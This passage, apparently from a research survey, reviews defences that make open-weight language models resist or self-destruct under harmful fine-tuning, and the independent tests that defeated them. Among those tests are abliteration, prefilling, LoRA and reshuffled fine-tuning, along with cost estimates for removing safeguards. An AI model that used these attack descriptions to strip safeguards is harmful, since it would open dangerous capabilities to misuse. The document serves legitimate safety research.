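Two other groups published similar traps in 2025. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack during training, as Henderson's group did, but with a different aim. It calculates where one step of harmful training would take the weights, and trains the model to answer everything with the word "error" if its weights reach that point. On Google's Gemma 2, fine-tuning with 500 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers to 65.5 per cent without the trap and 11.3 per cent with it.

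In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method. They trained the model to answer harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with bullying a child might produce a short biography of J.K. Rowling. An attacker's training pushes the model away from these answers. The researchers reasoned that, because the answers are well written and sensible, the model should lose some of its general ability to write sensibly. A Llama 2 model trained this way scored 47 on a general knowledge test before malicious fine-tuning and 29 after.

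The drop in *SDD* is harder to interpret than the one in SEAM, because Chen and colleagues don't report how an unprotected model scored on the same test after the same attack. Heavy harmful fine-tuning can do a lot of damage by itself. Hossain and colleagues report one case in which it lowered a Qwen model's score on a hard knowledge test by about 41 percentage points. Wang and colleagues included the comparison, and their unprotected Llama 2 barely changed, so most of the damage in their experiment must come from the trap.

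All three traps assume that the attacker trains the model on written examples of harmful answers. An attacker can use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each harmful question, another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves more of the model's general ability than training on written examples does, and that CTRAP reduced the resulting harmfulness by only about 10 per cent.

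Their own defence, presented at a security conference in The Hague in November 2026, achieved a reduction of about 52 per cent. It trains the model to give nearly the same answer every time to a harmful question, which leaves the attacker little variety to reward. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Normal answers hardly ever use these tokens, but an attacker who suppresses the safe answers pushes the model towards them, and the noise then spoils its output. Feng and colleagues report that the defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks by 0.3 per cent and say that it can work alongside SEAM.

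Some newer methods aim to make the model resist harmful retraining instead of breaking under it. *Antibody* (2026) simulates a harmful training step, much as CTRAP does, but trains the model to keep refusing afterward. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop the model from learning a forbidden skill. It pushes the relevant internal signals into a range where the gradient is almost zero, so the model has little to learn from.

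*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and classes only CTRAP, SEAM and SDD as mainly self-destructive. It also finds that the protection of CTRAP and SDD weakened when an attacker trained for longer.

### How much of the mine is left

Just as the German T.Mi.Z.43 fuze reacted to attempts to disarm the mine, a self-destructive model reacts to attempts to remove its refusals. Neither is designed to react to being carried off. A thief can copy the model, run it and fine-tune it for ordinary work without setting off the trap. The trap is therefore no use to a company that mainly fears a commercial rival, who would have little reason to remove the refusals.

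The trap also hurts nobody. It doesn't damage the thief's computer or produce hidden flaws in software, so the owner avoids most of the legal trouble that comes with malicious code. But it does little to deter thieves, because a failed attempt loses them so little time. The standard attack on SEAM retrains the model on 1,000 short examples, which probably takes minutes on a data-centre chip.

Wang and colleagues stress how hard it is to repair a broken model. They trained one on 10,000 further examples, going through them 50 times, and its ability score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. But thieves would still have the original file, so few would bother trying to repair the broken model.

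The thief also controls the training. Someone fine-tuning a model can save it every few steps, test each version and keep the best, whereas an engineer who sets off a mine cannot stop the explosion partway. The trap works only if no version along the way is both harmful and capable, however the thief trains the model. Wang and colleagues tested a fair number of attacks, but left for later work one that targets a particular harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which is probably what a serious attacker would want. They also lacked the computing power to test very large models, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest model they used.

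### Whether honest fine-tuning can set it off

A farmer can set off a sensitive anti-handling device by accident, and an honest user might likewise break a model by fine-tuning it. SEAM's design gives some reassurance. If the gradients for useful and harmful answers point in opposite directions, a training step that reduces the error on useful answers increases the error on harmful ones, so ordinary fine-tuning should move the model further from breaking.

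The researchers' tests mostly agree. The table shows accuracy after honest fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Mathematics and logic questions | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical questions | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Law and politics questions | 52.8 | 53.5 |

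The differences are small and go both ways, though both mathematics scores fell slightly. The other two groups report similar results. On average, CTRAP matched the unprotected models in two of three honest tasks and lost 0.7 points in the third, although one Qwen model lost three points in mathematics. The SDD model's knowledge score rose from 47 to 49 after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Yi and colleagues also plot a "collapse loss" to show that their trap stays dormant in honest use. They say this loss rises when the trap is triggered, but by their own formula it should fall, so the accuracy scores are better evidence.

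However, film reviews and news articles are nothing like harmful data. The users most at risk are those whose legitimate work resembles it, such as a toxicology laboratory that trains a model on questions about poisons, or a publisher of crime fiction. Wang and colleagues ran one test of this kind, fine-tuning the protected model on 2,000 requests that sound alarming but are harmless. The model's general ability rose slightly, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent.

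That is encouraging, but the test used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the protected model's ability score only from about 51 to between 44 and 49. Since even harmful data did little damage with LoRA, alarming but harmless data was unlikely to do more. A fairer test would train all the weights on such data at a high learning rate.

In another experiment, the researchers built a trap using only seven of the fourteen kinds of harmful content in BeaverTails, then attacked the model with the other seven. The model still broke under strong attacks, and its ability score fell to 26.6. An owner would welcome this, since nobody can list every harmful use in advance. But it also gives some reason for concern, because the trap reacts to material its makers never showed it, and they have not established what else would trigger it.

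Fine-tuning on data that is only partly harmful does not seem to break the protected model. When a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, it kept its full ability and still refused harmful requests, while the unprotected model reached a harmfulness score of 76.6. A company that fine-tunes a protected model on customer messages and overlooks some abusive ones would probably still have a working model.

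An honest user who breaks a model can download it again. They lose the time spent on training and perhaps the chance to use the model for that purpose. Partial damage could be worse, because a model that is a few points less capable still writes fluently and its user may not notice. The owner can warn people, since the trap doesn't depend on secrecy. Wang and colleagues have published the code for theirs.

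## Models trained to keep their safeguards, and how they fared in independent tests

A self-destructing model loses its abilities when someone retrains it for harm, but the attacker can start again from a fresh copy and try another method. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep the model's safeguard working through the retraining, so that a fresh copy doesn't help. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At least three other groups have since attacked it.

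### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them within a limited budget, such as 500 training steps. They did not try to stop an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards.

They applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, mainly to remove expert knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For biology, the training had five parts:

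1. Install an ordinary safeguard, by training the model until text about the forbidden subject produces random noise in its internal signals. Fine-tuning easily removes this safeguard if nothing reinforces it.
2. In the inner loop, copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with one of six simulated attacks, which differ in their data and step size.
3. At intervals during the attack, test the copy on forbidden material it has not trained on, and calculate which change to its weights would make it do worse.
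4. In the outer loop, apply that change to the original model, together with a change that keeps the model good at ordinary text.
5. Discard the copy and repeat, 750 times in all.

In symbols, the training looks for starting weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the different attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model still does badly on the forbidden subject. L_retain is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its internal signals for that text have hardly changed. The two λs set how much each goal counts. The developer wants a model that stays bad at the forbidden subject after the simulated attacks and loses as little general ability as possible.

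The fourth part is a shortcut, used because tracing how billions of starting weights affect a whole attack would be impractical. Its weakness is that a change that helps at the end of an attack may not help the original model, 64 steps earlier.

Henderson's group had used a similar loop for its self-destructing model, training it to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large language model, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so the attacker soon recovered. They had more success maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, and a model that gave them all equal probability would have the maximum entropy of ln(128,256), or about 11.8. Training for high entropy eventually kept the attacked copy's entropy high through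 all 64 steps.

### What TAR achieved in its makers' own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured forbidden knowledge with a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but not the material itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning attacks, averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. The last two columns give scores on a broad test of general knowledge before any attack.

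| Subject | Unprotected | Best older method, attacked | TAR, attacked | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The older methods lost most of their effect under attack, while TAR kept the model's score on forbidden subjects fairly close to chance. TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, and the biology version lost about 30 per cent of its above-chance score. A developer can choose a milder setting by lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1. The biology model then scored 62.5 on general knowledge, but attacks raised its score on the forbidden subject to 39.9.

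TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 64 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 73 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training. Before tampering, the TAR model was easier to trick, with 31 per cent of attempts succeeding compared with 15 per cent for the ordinary model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

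Fine-tuning for harmless purposes still worked. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its score on the forbidden subject by only two. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn users to keep the forbidden subject out of their training data, because when TAR resists an attack, the model's general ability usually drops too. In this respect a TAR model behaves rather like a self-destructing one, and a biology company could accidentally break it by fine-tuning it on biology data.

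The training ran on eight data-centre chips. It used 750 rounds of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps of simulated attack, nearly a hundred times as many as one of the 500-step test attacks. Minefields reverse this imbalance, since a few cheap anti-handling devices can create a great deal of work for the clearance team. However, a model's developer has to do the training only once for all the copies.

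### Running the same attack again

The first release of TAR, in August 2024, came with the stronger claim that the safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the published model and the original code. Their group, from Princeton University and Google, included Peter Henderson, who had led the first work on self-destructing models.

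They ran three of the original attacks on the biology model five times each, with the training data in a different random order each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the forbidden score to around 45 per cent. In its best run, each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, not far below the unprotected model's. Scientists would normally average the five runs, but the best run matters here because an attacker can keep that result and discard the others.

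Tamirisa and colleagues looked into the discrepancy and found that their data-shuffling software had not varied the order as instructed, so they had tested TAR only against orders already used in training. With the fault corrected, the protection held for 500 steps whatever the order, but whether it still held by 1,000 steps depended on chance. They presented the work at a leading machine learning conference in April 2025, and in the revised paper they write of "hundreds of steps".

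Qi and colleagues' reruns do not contradict the narrower claim, because their attacks ran for 1,000 steps. But this is a weak defence, since the attacker decides when to stop. TAR's developers had also found in their own tests that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, largely defeated it. Only two of the 28 attacks in the first release used LoRA, and 20 were variations on one method and one set of data, so the failure was not apparent from the average.

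Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, which changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. With training settings that kept those early steps under control, the attack recovered most of the forbidden knowledge every time. TAR had apparently made the model harder to fine-tune, but an attacker who noticed this could overcome it by training more carefully.

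The first TAR model's score rose from near chance to over 45 per cent, even without fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual conversation format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to forbidden material that had slipped into their ordinary training data, and they removed it. The corrected model no longer had the weakness, but according to Qi and colleagues it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

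A second defence, described in *Representation Noising* (2024), did no better. It turns the model's internal signals for harmful questions into noise, without TAR's simulated attacks. Its makers reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues again changed only the order of the data, and at the higher learning rates their best runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The defence's makers had already acknowledged in an appendix that the method was very sensitive to random choices and that a stronger attack defeated it.

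Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim less and say exactly what they tested. They point to the ratings for safes, a common one of which means that an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. Nobody takes that to mean the safe is impregnable. A similar rating for TAR would have to specify 500 fine-tuning steps and state that it doesn't cover LoRA.

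### Nine attacks on 21 models

Defences tested separately are hard to compare because each group picks its own attacks and measure of success. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to put many models through the same tests. They cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best resist several hundred.

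The researchers used nine attacks on each of 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences, including the published TAR model. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. This came to 7,560 trials, a much more thorough search than in earlier tests.

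The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition the results could mislead, because the version of a model with the highest harmfulness score may have lost too much ability to be of much use to a criminal.

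Six of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful material:

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Training on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak that sets the model's goals against each other | 0.84 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Training in a backdoor that switches refusals off | 0.79 |
| Training in other languages | 0.76 |
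| Training on requests in an unusual style | 0.76 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to bypass a model's refusals. The attack at the top of the table was the most harmful of the nine for 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning was small. The seventh attack altered the model's internal signals while it was running and affected the larger models less. The other two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which still raised harmfulness somewhat.

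Every model failed against at least one attack, and each model's worst score was above 0.74. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A smaller trial on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

TAR did best of the defended models, lowering Llama 3's worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45 for the unprotected version. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong form, and when Hossain and colleagues marked those by their content, the score rose only to 24. The TAR model may therefore seem safer partly because it is less capable, since a vague or muddled answer to a harmful request also gets a lower harmfulness score.

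How much TAR helped also depended on the marker. A second automatic marker gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the unprotected model. That is a far bigger improvement than in the worst-case scores. An attacker who tried only one or two attacks might well have given up.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. SDD, one of the self-destructing methods, was among them:

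- SDD and three others (Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models trained to follow instructions.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 per cent to below 10, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more.
- TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

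These figures may be a little unfair to some of the methods. Hossain and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which might not suit other models. They also found that ordinary training on CTRL's data did just as much damage as CTRL. But when they searched for better settings for two of the defences, neither withstood a full-strength attack, and the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher.

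### Attacks that skip the training

All of these defences concentrate on fine-tuning. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and the self-destructing method SEAM with two well-known attacks that involve no training. Abliteration finds the internal signal associated with refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

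Abliteration was a far stronger attack than prefilling on large models. It got past SEAM nearly as often as an unprotected model. TAR held up much better, though far from perfectly, but it had again lost the most ability, scoring 47 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 63 for SEAM and 68 for the unprotected model. Prefilling mattered more on small models, where adding it to abliteration sometimes raised the success rate substantially.

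Kuo and colleagues' method of counting favours the attacker, because they tried up to 96 versions of abliteration on each request and counted a success if any version worked. But a person with the weights can do the same, and about ten versions, chosen in advance on other requests, achieved most of the same effect. They also trained their own copies of TAR using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, where the original used 64, so the original might have done somewhat better.

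They proposed their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows TAR's pattern but simulates a different attack. During training, a program abliterates a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make such answers less likely. ART made abliteration noticeably less successful in every model they tried, and developers can add it to other defences.

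ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together gave the best all-round protection in the study, but a large share of both kinds of attack still succeeded. ART also raised one small model's refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11 per cent, but reduced them in a model that already had TAR.

### Why the safeguards come off

Abliteration adds no information to a model, so if an abliterated model gives a detailed harmful answer, it must already have been able to produce that answer, and the safeguard only blocked it. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". Alignment is shallow in this sense when training changes how the model begins its answer but leaves the information in the model mostly unchanged.

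Harmless fine-tuning can perhaps be expected to weaken defences meant to preserve refusals. It is more surprising that it also weakened TAR's biology model, which was trained to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned that model on the ordinary text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. This text could not have taught the model the dangerous knowledge, yet its score on questions about that knowledge largely recovered, so much of the knowledge was still there. With the noise-based defence, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

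Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights, in a form the model could not readily use. Pretraining on a vast amount of text had spread it across billions of weights, and a few hundred or thousand further training steps seem only to have blocked access to it. Restoring that access is much easier for an attacker than teaching a model biology.

The other difficulty is that the defender trains against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues found that an early version of their method, TAR, did badly against an attack that combined ordinary text with forbidden text, and the forbidden score rose to 58.7 per cent. When they added a short version of this attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. The change also helped against other attacks, and the overall average fell from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent.

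They took this as evidence that developers can patch such weaknesses. Developers can do so before release, but a later patch does not change the copies people already have. An attacker with one of those copies can study the finished defence for as long as they like, read the paper that explains it, and choose a method its makers left out. The Viet Cong had the same advantage in Phuoc Tuy once they had an intact specimen of the standard anti-lift device.

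More simulated attacks would help up to a point. TAR's protection lasted longer when Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the inner loop from 8 steps to 64, and it carried over to attacks several times longer than that. But each new attack adds to the computation needed for training, and a stronger defence has so far usually meant a less capable model. Simulated attacks also can't cover every possible way to change a model's 8 billion weights.

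### Whether the extra cost deters weak attackers

Defenders of this work can reasonably reply that a safeguard does not have to stop every attacker to be worth having. Tamirisa and colleagues never promised more than that. They write that attackers can eventually get round tamper-resistance and that it should supplement other measures. They also argue that developers owe the public reasonable care, so a company that releases a model anyone can easily turn to serious harm may face legal liability. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may make tampering harder for some attackers.

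TamperBench provides some evidence for the reply. Hossain and colleagues repeated the LoRA attack in a weaker form, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. Under this weaker attack, a well-tuned version of Booster, which trains the model so that harmful steps have less effect, cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It reduced a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and a version of TAR reduced another Llama model's from 0.39 to 0.22.

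Fine-tuning a model on data that is only 2 per cent harmful looks more like a company's carelessness than a crime. A defence that preserves refusals after such an accident is useful if it doesn't make the model much less capable. But someone who wants to remove the safeguard has no reason to stop at 2 per cent when they could use only harmful data.

Whether the defences deter deliberate but poorly funded attackers depends on what an attack costs. Researchers usually measure attacks in training steps, and dollar figures are scarce. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that fine-tuning a model with about 7 billion weights for 10,000 steps costs around $200. That estimate is for attacking a model whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of its training data, but a step should cost about the same for TAR.

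At an estimated two cents a step, a 500-step attack costs $10 and a 1,000-step attack costs $20. This is consistent with the cost of a real training run. A thousand steps with 64 examples each cover 64,000 examples, and the Stanford group paid less than $100 in 2023 to train Alpaca on 52,000. If one attempt in five succeeds, as the reruns by Qi and colleagues suggest it might, an attacker using 1,000-step attacks can expect to pay about $100 for a success. Forty attempts of 500 steps would cost only $400. Abliteration costs even less because it needs no training.

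These sums would not deter a student, let alone a criminal group. Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money, because an attacker must choose the settings and recognise when an attack has worked. But according to the essay, AI agents can increasingly do this work for people who lack the skill, and TamperBench already automates the search for settings.

The essay also calculates how much better a defence would have to be to keep the cost of removing a safeguard above $10,000 for three years. If computing gets cheaper only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the cost must start at 10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If algorithms also keep improving at their recent pace, the combined factor is 4.2 a year and the cost must start above $700,000. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the $200 that the essay gives for the best defence available.

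Larger models might be better protected simply because each step costs more. The essay expresses this as

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)^k

where C₀ is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N₀ weights, C is the cost for one with N weights, and k describes how quickly the cost rises with size. With k = 1, the cost rises in proportion. A safeguard that takes $200 to remove at 7 billion weights would then take $20,000 at 700 billion, which still falls short of $27,000. Reaching $700,000 would require a k of almost 1.8.

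The essay found no published measurement of k for any safeguard. The value of k could even be below 1, because larger models tend to learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer steps. In Hossain and colleagues' trial, a 70-billion-weight model's safeguards failed after training on 64 examples, but the model had no special defence, so the result is weak evidence of how TAR would perform at that size. Testing TAR on models of several sizes would be one of the more useful experiments in the field, though expensive.

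Cost also matters less to the attackers who could do the most damage. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and people, and according to the essay, anyone who can pay for these may not mind spending another $10,000 on computing.

For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would be wise to assume that someone will remove the safeguards within days, and to test what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offered software for such tests and found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models were running them rigorously.

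## Models that never learned the dangerous material

TAR and similar methods mostly block access to knowledge that a model has already learned, and attackers find ways to restore that access. A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data, so the model never learns their contents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models they trained from scratch. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the British government's AI Security Institute.

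### Finding the documents

The main training set had about 410 million documents, mostly web pages. Having a capable AI model read them all would have cost too much, so the researchers designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had picked these out of 15,231 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, as about 92 per cent did.
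2. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, read the rest and removed whatever it judged too close to the dangerous subjects.

Using both stages on all the data added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training set. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of the relevant ones. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

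Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took 128 data-centre chips about five days. The contract for all the project's training runs came to $476,000. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the project, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the expense makes such work rare in public research. She said AI companies can afford it but reveal little about their training data.

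To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of the public test that TAR's makers had used. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on it, when random guessing should give 25. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a version that hides the four options from the model and checks which answer it considers most likely. The table gives scores in per cent:

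| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, with the classifier added for the last tenth of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. That remaining lead came from knowledge the filter had missed, skill at guessing, or both. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities.

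### What fine-tuning restored

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subjects. The longest attacks went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Qi and colleagues had needed at most 1,000 steps to defeat TAR. The filtered models learned some of the material, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that they stayed well below the unfiltered model.

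O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking on unfiltered models. This defence trains a small set of extra weights to turn the model's internal signals for forbidden text in a direction unrelated to the original. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any fine-tuning, but filtering withstood more than ten times as many steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train, so nobody has compared it directly with filtering.

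The difference was clearest after fine-tuning on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, much as training on ordinary text had restored the knowledge in TAR's biology model. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, presumably because the models had little hidden knowledge to restore.

The resistance looks less impressive when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50 in rented chips. They treat the attack as recovering everything the filter removed, which doesn't match O'Brien's own account, so $50 may buy only a partial recovery. Still, an attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford 100,000.

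The attacker also needs the right text, which may cost far more than the chips. The makers of the public test spent over $200,000 on it and its accompanying papers, which cover only harmless neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, but this is a guess, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out how good the material would have to be. The first person to collect it could also pass it on.

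The researchers tried to strengthen the defence by teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors, then added these versions to the training data. This slowed relearning slightly on one version of the test, but it often raised the model's score on other measures. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

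### Attacks that did better

In one tampering test, the filtered models did worse than models protected by circuit breaking. The attack alters a model's internal signals while it is running. The researchers searched for a change that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tried the same change on new questions. It worked surprisingly well when the model could see the answer options, but failed when they were hidden. The attack adds hardly any biology knowledge, so it may just have made the model better at choosing among the answers it could see, as the researchers also suspect. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the attack less effective.

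A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking made it hard for a model to use the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But fine-tuning the model and then supplying the summary defeated every combination of defences the researchers tried.

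They reply that someone who has found the document could just read it. That is fair when the answer is in the summary, and they deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could answer with the document in hand. It is less reassuring when the reader doesn't understand the document or has to combine fifty of them, and a stronger model would help more with both. The models in this study were weak even for their size, so we can learn little from them about how much a leading model could do with a folder of papers.

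### Facts and skills

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small and recognisable set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective at removing whole fields of knowledge than at preventing particular behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive.

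Programming is a harder case because writing software that breaks into a computer requires much the same skills as writing software that tests its security. If a developer removed every document that teaches those skills, few programmers would want the model. The developer could remove only the descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that programs well might work out some of those attacks itself.

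Even when the target is weapons, the filter has to separate dangerous material from ordinary science. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filtering removed a third of the model's harmful knowledge by this measure, with no significant loss elsewhere. Stricter settings began to reduce the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

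One of their results shows that filtering can fail. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it only to double-check what a cheaper one had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data had slightly more harmful knowledge than the unfiltered one. A developer discovers such a failure only after paying to train a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists slow feedback, expense and errors as the main difficulties of this research.

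### Finer filters and larger models

Much of the waste in filtering training data comes from throwing out a whole document because of a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had only 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and models that small know too little about weapons to test, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

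To predict medical text as badly as the largest token-filtered model, an unfiltered model would have needed less than a 7,000th of the computation. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's performance in ordinary biology, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

Restoring full medical knowledge to the largest filtered model by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an older method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals for a forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

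Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models of proteins instead of language. Researchers write a protein as a string of letters, one for each building block, and the model learns to fill in missing letters. The makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viruses out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones gained only 36 per cent as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the unfiltered ones. The filtered models did just as well on other proteins.

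Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This is close to the worst case for filtering, because most of the missing data is public. The researchers concluded that controlling access to the data or the models may also be necessary.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of k, the exponent that describes how the computation needed to remove a safeguard grows with model size. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on tamper resistance had found no measurement of it. Full recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 units of computation for the protein model with 650 million weights and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion. A model 4.6 times as large therefore needed three to six times as much computation to retrain, which puts k between about 0.7 and 1.2. If the trend continued to a trillion weights, a $60 attack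 would cost between $3,500 and $64,000. This extrapolates far beyond the protein models tested, and k was higher between the smaller sizes, but the result gives no reason to expect that size alone will make filtered models safe from a well-funded attacker.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

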